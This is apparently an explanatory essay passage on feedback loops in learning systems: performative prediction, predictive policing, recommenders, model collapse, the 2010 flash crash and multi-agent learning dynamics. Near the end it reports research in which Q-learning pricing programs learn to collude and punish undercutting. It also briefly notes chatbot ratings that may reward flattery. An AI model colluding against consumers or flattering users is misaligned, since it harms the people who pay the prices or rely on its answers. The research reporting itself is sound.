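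A searchable memory weakens one of the essay's objections, that the stored text cannot keep growing. An agent can keep millions of notes and read only the few that seem relevant. But this works only if the search finds the right notes, and the few it retrieves have a great deal of influence, as the refund example shows. Reading notes also takes extra compute for every answer, whereas a change to the weights does not.

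SEAL's results offer some evidence both for keeping information in context and for training it into the weights. Zweiger and colleagues chose passages that the model could understand well in context. Even after the best training, the model answered fewer than half of the questions from its weights, so context was clearly better for looking up facts. On the puzzles, the model gave no correct answers with examples in its context and 72.5% correct answers after changes to its weights, though the selection of puzzles favoured the weights. An agent may therefore do best to keep facts in notes and learn at least some skills through training.

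In late 2026 the leading laboratories still relied on numbered model versions and stored text. There is no public evidence that any of them had released a general-purpose model that updates its weights from each user's conversations.

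## Systems that change the people they learn from

Even a model whose weights stay fixed for months can affect what its successor learns, because people act on its output and their actions affect the next round of training data. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank. If the bank's model rates an applicant as likely to default, the bank charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. If the applicant does default, the bank records it, and the record seems to confirm the prediction.

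A prediction that influences its own outcome in this way is called *performative*. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) traces the idea back almost a century to work on economic forecasting. The influence can confirm the prediction or undermine it. Users click on what a recommender ranks highly, which makes the ranking look right, while drivers who all follow a traffic forecast can jam the road it predicted would be clear.

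### Retraining on data that depend on the model

Perdomo and colleagues write the distribution of inputs and outcomes as a function of the model, $D(\theta)$, where $\theta$ stands for the parameters of the model in use. Each retraining then picks the parameters that would have done best on the data produced under the previous ones:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D(\theta_t)}\, \ell(z;\theta)$$

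Here $\ell$ is the loss and $z$ a data point. A *stable point* is a model that retraining leaves unchanged:

$$\theta_S = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D(\theta_S)}\, \ell(z;\theta)$$

Suppose a model predicts a single average, and the true average equals 10 plus $e$ times the model's last prediction. If the first prediction is 0, retraining gives these values:

| Retraining | e = 0.5 | e = 1.2 | e = −1.2 |
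|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 15 | 22 | −2 |
| 3 | 17.5 | 36.4 | 12.4 |
| 4 | 18.75 | 53.7 | −4.9 |
| 5 | 19.4 | 74.4 | 15.9 |
| Long run | Settles at 20 | Grows without limit | Swings ever more widely |

The stable point is $10/(1-e)$, and each retraining multiplies the distance from it by $e$. For $e = 1.2$ a stable point exists, at −50, but retraining moves away from it. (Real averages have limits, so a real loop would eventually get stuck at a limit or bounce between two.)

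Perdomo and colleagues prove a general version. Retraining converges to a unique stable point if

$$\varepsilon < \frac{\gamma}{\beta}$$

where the constants have these meanings:

- $\varepsilon$ is the sensitivity of the data, the furthest that the distribution can move when the parameters move by one unit. The distance between two distributions is the least work it takes to turn one into the other, like moving a heap of earth.
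- $\beta$ limits how fast the slope of the loss can change when the parameters or the data change.
- $\gamma$ is the least amount by which the loss curves upwards. A sharply curved loss has a well-defined minimum, which a small change in the data can't move far.

Each retraining then multiplies the distance to the stable point by at most $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$, which is less than 1. In the example, with squared error as the loss, $\beta$ equals $\gamma$ and $\varepsilon$ is the absolute value of $e$, so the condition is that $e$ lies between −1 and 1.

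If any of the assumptions fails, retraining may not converge. *Optimal Classification under Performative Distribution Shift* (2024) found that in simulated classification tasks, retraining diverged as soon as the model's influence was more than negligible. Often, though, only some of the data respond to the model, and *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that retraining then converges under a weaker condition. If 30% of the data in the example ignored the prediction, an $e$ of 1.2 would act like 0.84, and retraining would converge.

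The original condition also excludes most neural networks, because their loss is not convex in the weights. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) instead requires the loss to be convex in the model's predictions. It still assumes that a small change in the predictions can't cause a large change in the data.

### A stable model can be a bad one

Suppose the average in the example is the bank's default rate in percent, and $e$ is 0.5. Retraining settles on a prediction of 20%, and 20% of customers do default, so the model would appear well calibrated in any test on fresh data. But only 10% would have defaulted if the bank had predicted 0% and charged accordingly, so the model's predictions cause half of the defaults. More retraining can't reveal this, because the bank has no data on what its customers would have done at the lower rate.

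A stable model isn't necessarily the most accurate one either. Perdomo and colleagues call a model *performatively optimal* if it has the lowest possible loss on the data that results from its own use. Their example is a biased coin whose bias depends partly on the prediction. With numbers added, suppose two groups are equally large, and an outcome occurs for 70% of one and 30% of the other when the model predicts the same rate for both. Suppose also that predicting a difference widens the true difference by a fifth of the predicted one. The stable model predicts 75% and 25%, which match the true rates. The optimal model predicts 83% and 17%, although the true rates are then about 77% and 23%. Its average squared error is still lower, 0.183 compared with 0.188, because exaggerating the difference moves the true rates closer to 0% and 100%, which makes the outcomes easier to predict.

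The gain is small here, and Perdomo and colleagues prove that stable and optimal models are close together when the model's influence is weak. But a company that judged models only by their accuracy after deployment would have some reason to prefer one that makes people more predictable.

### When retraining doesn't settle

Perdomo and colleagues also describe a case with no stable point. Suppose an app forecasts the chance of a jam on a road, and drivers avoid the road if the forecast is 50% or more. A forecast of 100% keeps the road clear, so retraining changes the forecast to 0%. This attracts drivers and causes a jam, so the next retraining changes it back to 100%, and each forecast is wrong by 100 percentage points.

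Thresholds like this are common. Doctors, for instance, may treat every patient whose estimated risk exceeds some level. In *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, Farina and Perdomo (2026) therefore consider the requirement that data respond smoothly to the model plainly false in practice. They show that, for convex losses, a company can always reach stability by choosing at random among several models. The app could pick at random each day between a forecast of 50% and one just below it. The road would then jam on about half of the days. This would be stable, because no fixed forecast would do better on average, but the forecasts would give drivers almost no information.

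Their method also needs a number of deployments roughly proportional to the number of parameters, which rules it out for an LLM with billions of weights. Online gradient descent is an alternative, since Zinkevich's regret bound holds even if the data change in response to the learner. A random choice among all the versions the algorithm has produced becomes stable as the algorithm's average regret shrinks.

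A developer who insists on a single stable model may have to search for a very long time. Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (*On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction*, 2026) prove that just past the convergence threshold, finding such a model can be as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game, a problem with no known efficient method. This result applies to models with many parameters, whereas the model in the table is a single number that can be found by hand.

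Retraining can even become chaotic, according to Piliouras and Yu (2022), in *Multi-agent Performative Prediction*. They study a model that predicts an outcome from two features whose weights add up to 1, and adjusts the weights in steps instead of refitting them completely. The outcome responds in the opposite direction to the model, with strength $L$. In their simulation the first weight, $p$, follows the rule

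$$p_{t+1} = \frac{p_t}{p_t + (1-p_t)\, e^{\,20\eta(1+L)(p_t - 0.7)}}$$

where $\eta$ is the step size, the $e$ is now the mathematical constant 2.718, and 0.7 is the stable point. Take $L = 14$ and a starting weight of 0.2. With a step size of 0.02, the rule gives 0.834, 0.692 and 0.702, and soon settles at 0.7. With 0.05 it gives 0.998, 0.838, 0.394, 0.985 and 0.472, and never settles. The weights can't leave the range from 0 to 1, so the swings can't keep growing as they did for $e = -1.2$.

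Piliouras and Yu prove that for any fixed step size, a strong enough influence leads to chaos in systems of this kind. An $L$ of 14 is a very strong influence, though, since the outcome moves fourteen times as far as the model does. A single model will rarely have that much influence, but the influence of several models that predict the same outcome adds up.

Hardt is more optimistic about strong feedback when it is positive. His example is a platform that predicts how long people will watch a video and displays videos with high predictions more prominently. Viewing time then depends partly on the prediction and partly on a *stable signal*, something the model doesn't affect, such as the video's quality. He adds a penalty of strength $\delta$ on large predictions, which changes the rule in the table to

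$$x_{t+1} = \frac{10 + e\,x_t}{1+\delta}$$

With $e = 1.2$ and $\delta = 0.5$, predictions settle at 33.3 minutes instead of growing without limit. They are too low, since people then watch for 10 + 1.2 × 33.3 = 50 minutes. But the prediction for a second video with a stable signal of 5 instead of 10 settles at 16.7 minutes, so the platform still ranks the two correctly.

This works because prominence has the same effect on both videos. If $e$ is 0.5 for the better video and 1.2 for the worse one, the same penalty leads to predictions of 10 and 16.7, so the worse video ranks higher. Hardt's formulas allow for such differences, and he notes that the result may then not follow the stable signal. That signal may also be something other than quality, such as the appeal of a misleading title that attracts viewers wherever the platform displays the video.

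Perhaps the most practical of Hardt's results is a way to measure the feedback. In the first column of the table, starting from 0, the prediction rises by 10 and then by 5, so $e$ must be 5/10. After two retrainings, the platform can therefore calculate that the stable point is 20. This method only works if nothing else changes in the meantime, which is unlikely on a platform whose users' tastes drift.

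### Patrols and crime records

In *predictive policing*, a program uses past crime records to decide where to send patrols. Patrols find crime only where they go, and the records they produce are used to direct later patrols. Ensign and colleagues wrote about this loop in 2018, and Hardt cites them among the researchers who worry that retraining will amplify a model's behaviour.

An invented model shows how this could happen. A city has two districts, and the north has twice as much crime as the south. A patrol records two crimes for each day it spends in the north and one for each day in the south. Each day the program picks one district to patrol at random, with probability proportional to the number of crimes recorded there so far. Each district starts with ten recorded crimes.

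A record in the north attracts patrols just as a record in the south does, but each patrol it attracts brings back twice as many new records. Writing $N$ and $S$ for the two totals, and ignoring chance, we get

$$\frac{dN}{dS} = \frac{2N}{S}$$

so $N$ grows as the square of $S$. When the north has 10,000 records, the south has about 316. The south has a third of the city's crime but now gets 3% of the patrols, and its share keeps falling.

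The records can become lopsided even when both districts have the same amount of crime. If each district starts with one record and every patrol finds one crime, the process is a Pólya urn, in which every long-run split is equally likely. So there is a 50% chance that one district ends up with more than three quarters of the patrols.

One correction is to divide each record by the chance that a patrol would be in that district that day. A crime found in a district with a 10% chance of a patrol counts as ten. The corrected records then grow on average by two a day in the north and one in the south, so the program learns the true ratio. But the department has to keep sending some patrols to both districts, and a few heavily weighted records from a rarely visited district make the estimate noisy.

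Real departments also receive crime reports from residents, whether or not a patrol is nearby. Suppose these add two records a day in the north and one in the south. Without correction, the north's share of patrols now settles at about 73% instead of approaching 100%. That is still above the north's 67% share of crime, so residents' reports weaken the loop but don't remove it.

Deterrence works against the loop. Perdomo and colleagues note that patrols may prevent crime, in which case records in a heavily patrolled district could fall and the program would send patrols elsewhere. The invented model leaves this out, along with commanders who overrule the program and officers who decide which offences to record. Weighting the records doesn't remove the bias that arises when officers write up minor offences in one district and ignore them in the other. Whether a real department's records run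 away depends on the strength of each of these effects, which has to be measured in that department.

### Do recommenders change what people want?

Behdin and colleagues write that a recommender changes a user's preferences by repeatedly suggesting certain content. Farina and Perdomo say that forecasts of people's preferences on social media shape their true preferences. Both papers use the claim as an illustration and present no experiment to support it.

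It is hard to tell from ordinary usage data whether a recommender has changed a user's taste. Suppose a user likes cooking and history equally and watches a third of the videos on each that appear in her feed. If the feed contains nine cooking videos for every history video, 90% of the videos she watches will be about cooking, although her taste hasn't changed. A recommender that retrains on these records without adjusting for what it displayed will overestimate her interest in cooking. Someone who studies the same records may wrongly conclude that the recommender changed her taste.

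A better test would randomly assign users to different feeds for some weeks and then offer everyone the same selection. If the groups still choose differently, the feeds have changed the users. Repeating the offer a few months later would help distinguish a lasting preference from a habit that fades.

If such an experiment finds no effect, its size and length determine which effects it has ruled out. Suppose 20% of people would normally choose a cooking video. With 1,000 people in each group, two standard errors of the difference between groups is about 3.6 percentage points. Reducing that to one point takes 12,800 people per group. A feed that shifted choices by 0.1 points a week would take ten weeks to produce a one-point difference, but at the same pace the difference would reach 26 points after five years. A null result from a short experiment is therefore good evidence against large,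 quick effects but weak evidence against slow ones. Slow effects may still not exist, since people also hear from friends, teachers and other media, which may counteract a feed.

An experiment on individual users also misses changes in the videos available. If a recommender favours cooking videos, more people will make them, and users in both groups will see them. Lyft had a similar problem when two groups of passengers shared the same drivers.

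We can be fairly confident that recommenders affect what people watch, because people can hardly choose videos they never see. But we can't tell from the number of clicks whether recommenders also affect what people want. Companies that train chatbots on ratings have the same difficulty, because ratings like those behind the GPT-4o update can rise because the answers have improved or because users have come to expect flattery.

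### People who adapt on purpose

In *strategic classification*, people know or guess a model's rule and change what it measures to get a better result. Spammers do this when they write "v.ia.g.ra" to get past a filter. The bank's customers in the earlier example weren't trying to influence the model. They defaulted because their loans were expensive, which could happen to someone who had never heard of the model.

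Perdomo and colleagues simulated strategic loan applicants, starting from real credit data. An applicant can change some features, such as the number of open credit lines, but not others, such as age. Lowering a feature with weight $\theta$ by an amount $d$ improves the applicant's score by $\theta d$ and costs $d^2/(2\varepsilon)$, where a large $\varepsilon$ means that change is cheap. The best choice is

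$$d = \varepsilon\theta$$

so applicants manipulate most where the bank's model has the largest weights. With a weight of 0.5 and an $\varepsilon$ of 2, everyone closes one credit line. By assumption, this doesn't change anyone's risk of default. If the influence is weak enough to meet the condition $\varepsilon < \gamma/\beta$, retraining still converges to a stable model.

Such applicants are probably easier to handle than real ones. If everyone closes one credit line, the order of the applicants stays the same, and the bank can adjust its threshold. Suppose instead that only applicants with a financial adviser know about the rule. One who has closed his fourth line now looks the same as an honest applicant with three, so the number of lines becomes less informative. Retraining then gives that number less weight, which makes manipulation less worthwhile, and the number becomes more informative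 again. The weight may settle or keep swinging, depending on how strongly people react.

The assumption that risk never changes also leaves out the useful kind of adaptation. An applicant who pays off a debt to improve her score may also become less likely to default. A bank that wants to encourage this has to give weight to things people can improve only by becoming more creditworthy, so it needs to know what causes default as well as what predicts it.

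Spammers are a harder case, because they may abandon a message as soon as a filter catches it. A small change in the filter can then cause a large change in the mail, so the convergence condition doesn't hold. Planning ahead is difficult too. Anagnostides and colleagues show that in strategic classification, even finding a rule that no single small change would improve can be computationally hard.

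### Models trained on other models' output

People also publish text and pictures that AI models have generated, and developers may then train new models on them. The deterioration that can follow is called *model collapse*. In a brief summary of the research, *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) says that repeated training on a model's own output makes the tails of the distribution, which are the rare words, facts and styles, disappear.

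Suppose a model uses a word in one of every 1,000 sentences, and a developer trains the next model only on 1,000 sentences generated by the first. The chance that none of them contains the word is $0.999^{1000}$, or 37%. In the simplest case, the next model then never uses the word, and no later model can recover it. A word that occurs in every tenth sentence is practically certain to appear in the sample. Over many rounds, rare words keep disappearing while the text still looks normal to most readers.

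In this example the loss comes entirely from the limited number of sentences. Hardt points out that with unlimited data and perfect training, a model trained only on its own output would stay exactly as it was. Real systems also lose rare material for other reasons. Programs that generate text usually choose among the more likely tokens, and training on human preferences makes a model's output less varied.

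Real data can prevent much of this. In Hardt's idealized model, a constant share $\lambda$ of each new training set comes from the latest model and the rest is fresh real data. After $t$ rounds, the share of the original error that remains is

$$\lambda^t$$

so even if 90% of the data is generated, about 35% of the error is left after ten rounds and 1% after 44. The survey *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (2023) describes an earlier proof that requires the share of generated data to be small enough. Hardt's result is probably more generous because he assumes that every model learns its training data perfectly.

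Developers can also keep the original data and add to it instead of replacing it. Hardt, citing Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024), reports that this can stabilize such loops. If the 1,000 original sentences stay in the training set, the rare word may become rarer as generated text accumulates, but it can't vanish from the data.

If the first model was wrong about something, keeping everything leaves its mistakes in the pool. Suppose each round adds the same amount of text, of which 10% is real. In Hardt's model, the error remaining after $t$ rounds is then proportional to $t^{-0.1}$, so halving it takes about 1,000 times as many rounds as have already passed. Training each model only on the latest batch, with the same 10% of real text, would halve the error in about seven rounds. It therefore makes sense to keep the original human text and discard old generated text, if the developer can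 tell them apart.

Old text doesn't contain new facts, however, so developers still need recent human writing. In Hardt's formulas the share of real data is known, but a developer who collects web pages may not know which ones people wrote.

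## Programs that react to one another

A model that trains on another model's text is exposed only to the other's past output. Many programs also react to one another while they run, sometimes within milliseconds. The result can surprise both owners even if neither program has changed since its last test.

### A $23 million book about flies

In the spring of 2011 a member of Michael Eisen's biology laboratory at Berkeley wanted to buy *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print textbook. Amazon listed 15 used copies, starting at $35.54, and two new ones, the cheaper priced at $1,730,045.91. Both new copies came from large, well-reviewed sellers. *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies* describes how Eisen checked the two prices every day until he had worked out the rules behind them.

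Once a day, a seller called profnath set its price to 0.9983 times the price of its rival, bordeebook. A few hours later bordeebook set its own price to 1.270589 times profnath's new one. Each full round therefore multiplied both prices by

$$0.9983 \times 1.270589 \approx 1.268$$

so they doubled in just under three days. When bordeebook charged $3,536,675.57, for example, profnath's next price was about $3,530,663, and bordeebook's was then about $4,486,022.

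Each rule makes sense on its own. A seller who owns a copy wants to undercut the competition slightly. Eisen guessed that bordeebook didn't own one, relied on its good ratings to attract buyers, and needed a margin to cover the cost of buying profnath's copy if someone ordered. Against a rival with a fixed price of $100, the first rule gives $99.83 and the second $127.06, and both prices stay there. A programmer who tested either program this way would have found nothing wrong. Prices kept rising because the product of the two multipliers was greater than 1, and each seller knew only its own multiplier.

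The price peaked at $23,698,655.93 on 18 April. The next day profnath's price dropped to $106.23, and bordeebook's followed it down to $134.97. If both sellers had kept their pricing rules after that, the book would have passed $23 million again in about seven weeks.

A small change would have made the loop stable. If bordeebook had charged the average of its usual price and a fixed $50, its price would have been $25 plus 0.635 times profnath's. The two programs would then have settled at about $68, because each round would have multiplied the distance from that price by 0.634. Programs that react to one another can be stable, provided that the reactions around the loop shrink a disturbance instead of enlarging it.

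### The crash of 6 May 2010

Nobody seems to have bought the book, but loops between trading programs can do more harm because the programs trade immediately. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices fell by 5% to 6% within minutes and then recovered almost as quickly. The staffs of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures, reconstructed the events in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010).

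The crash began in the E-mini, a contract whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. Investors were already nervous about Greek debt, and the value of waiting offers to buy E-minis had fallen from nearly $6 billion in the morning to $2.65 billion. At 2:32 p.m. a large mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time, and it finished in about 20 minutes. On an earlier occasion the company had needed more than five hours to sell as many contracts, using both manual trading and programs that also took account of price and time.

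The first buyers probably included *high-frequency traders*, firms whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second and seldom hold more than three or four thousand contracts. They built up about 3,300 contracts. Between 2:41 and 2:44 they sold about 2,000 of them, while trading nearly 140,000 contracts in total. All this trading raised the volume, so the mutual fund's program sold faster.

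A simplified calculation shows when such a loop keeps growing. Suppose each contract the program sells changes hands $k$ times in the next minute. The program then sells another $0.09k$ contracts for each one it sold, so its sales grow if $k$ is above 1/0.09, or about 11. If $k$ is 5, a sale of 1,000 contracts leads to 450 more, then about 200, and the extra sales die out after adding about 820. If $k$ is 12, the 1,000 contracts lead to 1,080, then 1,166, and so on until the program has nothing left to sell. The official report did not measure $k$, but it describes programs that passed the same contracts back and forth like a "hot potato". In 14 seconds, high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts and ended up with only about 200 more than before.

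The program's designers had used trading volume as a sign of how many buyers there were, which is reasonable on a normal day. But on 6 May volume was very high because there were so few lasting buyers, and by 2:45:28 the waiting offers to buy had fallen to less than 1% of their morning level. The exchange's software then halted E-mini trading for five seconds, after which prices stabilized and began to rise.

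There was a second crisis in individual shares. Many firms that normally stand ready to buy and sell had programmed their systems to pause when prices moved too far, so that people could check the data. Each pause was a sensible precaution, but together they removed buyers just when sellers needed them. Some orders could then be filled only at *stub quotes*, placeholder prices at which nobody expects to trade, and some shares traded for a penny and others for $100,000. Afterwards the exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities.

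As far as the regulators could tell, each of these programs did what its owners had set it to do, unlike the server at Knight Capital that still ran old code.

### Disputes over the cause

According to the official account, the mutual fund's order triggered the crash. The order was large, but the program executing it sold about 35,000 contracts between 2:32 and 2:45, while all traders with longer-term reasons to sell, including the fund, sold a net total of more than 80,000. At least half of that selling pressure therefore came from other traders.

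Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2010), in *The Flash Crash*, examined records that identify the account behind every E-mini trade on 6 May and the three days before. They concluded that high-frequency traders, whom many people had blamed, did not cause the crash but made it worse, because their programs tended to take the last contracts available at a given price just before the price moved. This speeds up small price changes on a quiet day, but on 6 May, when prices were already falling, it added to the fall. The official report agrees, but it drew on an early version of their analysis, so it is not independent confirmation.

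In 2015 the American government added another suspect, Navinder Singh Sarao, who traded from London. Prosecutors accused him of *spoofing*, which means placing large orders that one intends to cancel, to mislead other traders about supply and demand. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in *The Flash Crash: A New Deconstruction*, checked the accusation against every order in the E-mini market, millisecond by millisecond. There were far more offers to sell than to buy, but the excess was at prices well away from the current one, and on other days such imbalances had almost no effect on later prices. They consider it highly unlikely that Sarao caused the crash, and argue that even if he did, neither he nor anyone else could have foreseen it. The official account, by contrast, was consistent with their data. Sarao, who had helped the government identify other cheats, received a year of home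 detention in January 2020. The Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 'flash crash' gets no jail for spoofing* (2020) reported only that his trades "may have contributed" to the crash.

Aldrich and colleagues also noticed that reports of trades in a popular index fund began to arrive late around when the crash started. Prices began to recover just after the data feed labelled the late reports as delayed, which was also just after the five-second halt. The researchers could not tell whether traders withdrew because the data looked wrong, or whether the data was late because trading was so fast.

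Another explanation concerns *arbitrage*, buying something where it is cheap and selling it where it is expensive. This interaction normally stabilizes prices, since each trade narrows the gap between two markets. Menkveld and Yueshen suggest in *The Flash Crash: A Cautionary Tale About Highly Fragmented Markets* that arbitrage broke down on 6 May, so a large seller in one market could no longer reach the buyers in the others. According to INSEAD Knowledge, the shares whose prices first diverged between markets were also the first to crash. Before arbitrage broke down, it had also helped spread falling prices to shares, because traders who bought cheap E-minis sold shares at the same time.

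These explanations are mostly compatible. A large order can start a fall, fast traders can accelerate it, and a failure of arbitrage can deepen it. Spoofing looks like the weakest of the four. Nobody can rerun the day without one of these factors to see how much it mattered, and Aldrich and colleagues point out that outsiders don't know what rules the other trading programs followed.

### Why learners make things harder for one another

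The programs described so far followed fixed rules. If a program learns, its rivals have to deal with a rule that changes, partly in response to their own behavior.

Suppose a program learns which of two prices earns more. If customers behave the same way every day, it can try both prices often enough to find out. If its competitor is learning too, the profit from the high price depends on what the competitor currently charges, which depends on what the program charged last week. By the time the program has a good estimate of that profit, the estimate may be out of date. The program may also have no way to represent this dependence. *Coupled Replicator Equations for the Dynamics of Learning in Multiagent Systems* explains that a reinforcement learner has no information about the game it is playing and detects the other players only through the rewards it receives.

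Many proofs that a learning method finds the best policy assume that the same action in the same situation always has the same chances of success. This assumption can fail when another program in the same environment is also learning, because its responses may change. Zinkevich's regret bound still holds, but it is a weaker guarantee than it seems. It compares the learner's results with what the best fixed choice would have achieved against the moves that the learner's opponents actually made, and those opponents might have moved differently if the learner had made that choice.

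Players in a game may keep changing their strategies indefinitely, even if they all have low regret. In general, only the long-run frequencies of their combined moves approach a *coarse correlated equilibrium*, a pattern in which no player would gain by committing in advance to a single move instead.

### Chaos in rock-paper-scissors

In rock-paper-scissors the only *Nash equilibrium*, a situation where neither player can gain by changing strategy alone, is for both to play each move a third of the time. Sato, Akiyama and Farmer (2002), in *Chaos in learning a simple two-person game*, asked whether two players would get there if each simply made successful moves more frequent. If $x_i$ is how often the first player makes move $i$, it changes at the rate

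$$\frac{dx_i}{dt} = x_i\,\big[(Ay)_i - x\cdot Ay\big]$$

Here $y$ contains the second player's frequencies, $A$ is the table of the first player's payoffs, $(Ay)_i$ is the average payoff of move $i$, and $x\cdot Ay$ is the first player's overall average payoff. A move that does better than average therefore becomes more common. The second player learns in the same way from a payoff table $B$. A win is worth 1 and a loss −1. A tie is worth $\varepsilon$ to the first player and $-\varepsilon$ to the second, so one player's gain is always the other's loss.

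If the first player favours rock, the second shifts towards paper. This makes scissors more successful for the first player, which in turn makes rock more successful for the second. The players chase each other around the equilibrium, and a short calculation shows that they never reach it. Consider the sum

$$H = \ln x_1+\ln x_2+\ln x_3+\ln y_1+\ln y_2+\ln y_3$$

Each column of $A$ adds up to $\varepsilon$ and each column of $B$ to $-\varepsilon$, so adding up the six rates of change gives

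$$\frac{dH}{dt} = (\varepsilon - 3\,x\cdot Ay) + (-\varepsilon - 3\,y\cdot Bx) = -3\,(x\cdot Ay + y\cdot Bx) = 0$$

because the two players' payoffs cancel out. $H$ therefore stays the same forever. At the equilibrium it is about −6.59, its highest possible value. If both players start with 50% rock and 25% each of the other moves, $H$ is −6.93, and it will still be −6.93 after a million rounds of learning.

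When ties count for nothing, the frequencies go round in a regular way. When ties favour one player, some starting points lead to regular motion and others to chaos, where tiny differences grow as they did under the angle-doubling rule. The chaotic paths lie so closely between the regular ones that, according to *The Nash Equilibrium Revisited* (2007), one can't predict which kind an arbitrary starting point will produce.

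This chaos is hard to forecast but fairly harmless. Bielawski, Chotibut and colleagues (2025) note in *Heterogeneity, reinforcement learning, and chaos in population games* that both players in such games still earn, on average over time, what they would have earned at equilibrium.

It is also fragile. Chakraborty, Agarwal and Chakraborty (2023), in *Replicator-mutator dynamics of Rock-Paper-Scissors game*, added mistakes to the learning process and found that these can suppress chaos and lead the players to the equilibrium. A simple version is easy to check. If mistakes pull every frequency towards one third at a rate $\mu$, the first player's part of $dH/dt$ gains the term

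$$\mu\left(\frac{1}{3x_1}+\frac{1}{3x_2}+\frac{1}{3x_3}-3\right)$$

which is positive unless all three frequencies are equal. The second player's part gains a similar term. $H$ therefore rises until both players reach the equilibrium. Mistakes don't always help, though, and with other patterns of mistakes Chakraborty and colleagues still found endless cycles and chaos.

Learning can also fail to settle in games other than rock-paper-scissors. Galla and Farmer, in *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games*, generated two-player games with many moves and random payoffs. Depending on the settings, learning led to a single stable outcome, to one of a great many stable outcomes, or to chaos. Sanders, Farmer and Galla (2018), in *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players*, found that for games with many moves, the range of settings in which learning settles shrinks to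 nothing as the number of players grows. Real markets, however, don't have random payoffs. *Towards a taxonomy of learning dynamics in 2 x 2 games* (2017) found that chaos is possible even in games with two players and two moves, but notes that real players would probably change how they learn if it kept failing. A company would presumably also replace a pricing program that kept cycling through the same prices.

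### Fast learners on two roads

In rock-paper-scissors, the players want opposite things. Bielawski and colleagues studied the reverse case, in which everyone would benefit from spreading out, as when drivers choose between two roads. They proved that chaos can arise here too, and that it makes everyone worse off.

Suppose a share $x$ of the drivers takes the first road. The trip takes $40x$ minutes on that road and $60(1-x)$ minutes on the other. At $x = 0.6$ both take 24 minutes, which is also the lowest possible average. Each day the drivers shift towards the road that was faster:

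$$x' = \frac{x}{x+(1-x)\,e^{a(x-0.6)}}$$

where $a$ measures how strongly they react. (Piliouras and Yu's chaotic retraining follows a rule of the same form.)

If 20% of drivers start on the first road and $a$ is 6, the share goes to 73%, 55%, 62% and 59%, and soon settles at 60%. If $a$ is 20, it jumps to 99.9%, falls back to 20%, and keeps alternating. The swings look regular for a few days, but the low values gradually become less alike, and on day 16 only 2% of drivers take the first road. Over those 16 days the average trip takes about 40 minutes instead of 24.

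The average share is still close to 60%. To see why, write $u$ for $\ln\big(x/(1-x)\big)$, the logarithm of the odds that a driver takes the first road. The rule then becomes

$$u' = u + a\,(0.6 - x)$$

Since $u$ is always pulled back before it gets very large or very small, the pushes up and down cancel in the long run, so the average of $x$ must approach 0.6. Bielawski and colleagues prove this for populations in which people start with different habits and learn at different speeds. A planner who looked only at monthly averages would think the drivers had found the best solution.

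The drivers could avoid the swings by reacting less strongly or by making smaller and smaller adjustments, but then they would be slow to respond to a closed lane. A single online learner faces the same trade-off between speed and stability, but on a shared road, how fast each driver should adjust also depends on how fast the others do. In the researchers' simulations, chaotic traffic was sometimes more efficient than a regular cycle.

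### Programs that learn to keep prices high

Learning programs can also settle into a stable pattern that increases their own rewards but harms others. The best-known evidence comes from *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020), in which two identical pricing programs competed in a simulated market. Each program used *Q-learning*, a method that keeps a table of the estimated long-run profit from every price in every situation. Each could choose among 15 prices and remembered both firms' last prices, so its table covered 225 situations and held 3,375 estimates. The programs sometimes chose a price at random to explore, but did so less and less often. Nobody told them to cooperate, and they could communicate only through prices.

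Each product cost 1 to make. In a single round of normal competition both firms would charge about 1.47, while a monopolist selling both products would charge about 1.92. The researchers measured how far the programs got from the first outcome to the second:

$$\Delta = \frac{\bar\pi - \pi_N}{\pi_M - \pi_N}$$

where $\bar\pi$ is the average profit after learning, $\pi_N$ the competitive profit and $\pi_M$ the monopoly profit. In this market $\pi_N$ works out at about 0.22 per firm and $\pi_M$ at about 0.34, so a $\Delta$ of 85% means a profit of about 0.32. Across different speeds of learning and exploration, $\Delta$ was typically between 70% and 90%. It fell to 64% with three firms and 56% with four.

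A program may charge high prices simply because it has learned badly, so the researchers forced one program to cut its price and watched how the other responded. The other cut its own price in the next period, and both then returned to the old level over several periods. This response makes undercutting unprofitable. If both firms charge the monopoly price, a firm that undercuts in the most profitable way earns about 0.41 for one period instead of 0.34, a gain of about 0.07. But a single later period at the competitive price costs it about 0.11. When the researchers made the programs ignore future profits or removed their memory, so that retaliation could not deter undercutting, profits were much closer to the competitive level.

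One objection is that the programs learned slowly. They typically needed about 850,000 periods, or 97 years at one price change an hour. A company could train its program in a simulation first, as Calvano and colleagues point out. But it would have to simulate its competitor's program too. In *Robust Algorithmic Collusion*, Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn (2022) took programs that had learned to keep prices high together and matched them with partners they had not trained with. The high prices consistently broke down, although restricting the strategies that programs could learn made the collusion more robust. Since a new partner can disrupt collusion, an upgrade at one firm could change the behaviour of both firms' programs.

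Another objection concerns the design of the programs. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes (2022) found that prices were much closer to the competitive level if a program used its knowledge of demand to update its estimates for all prices, not just the one it had just charged. Calvano's programs had to try a lower price to learn what it would earn, and they eventually stopped trying. Real firms usually know a good deal about demand, but demand changes, and real markets have more than two identical products.

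Pricing programs may raise prices without threatening to punish one another. In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats*, Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues consider a firm that commits to a learning method with low regret, and a competitor that then chooses a strategy to earn as much as it can. They prove that prices can end up close to the monopoly level even if the competitor never reacts to the first firm, so a regulator who inspected either program for a punishment strategy would find none.

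### German petrol stations

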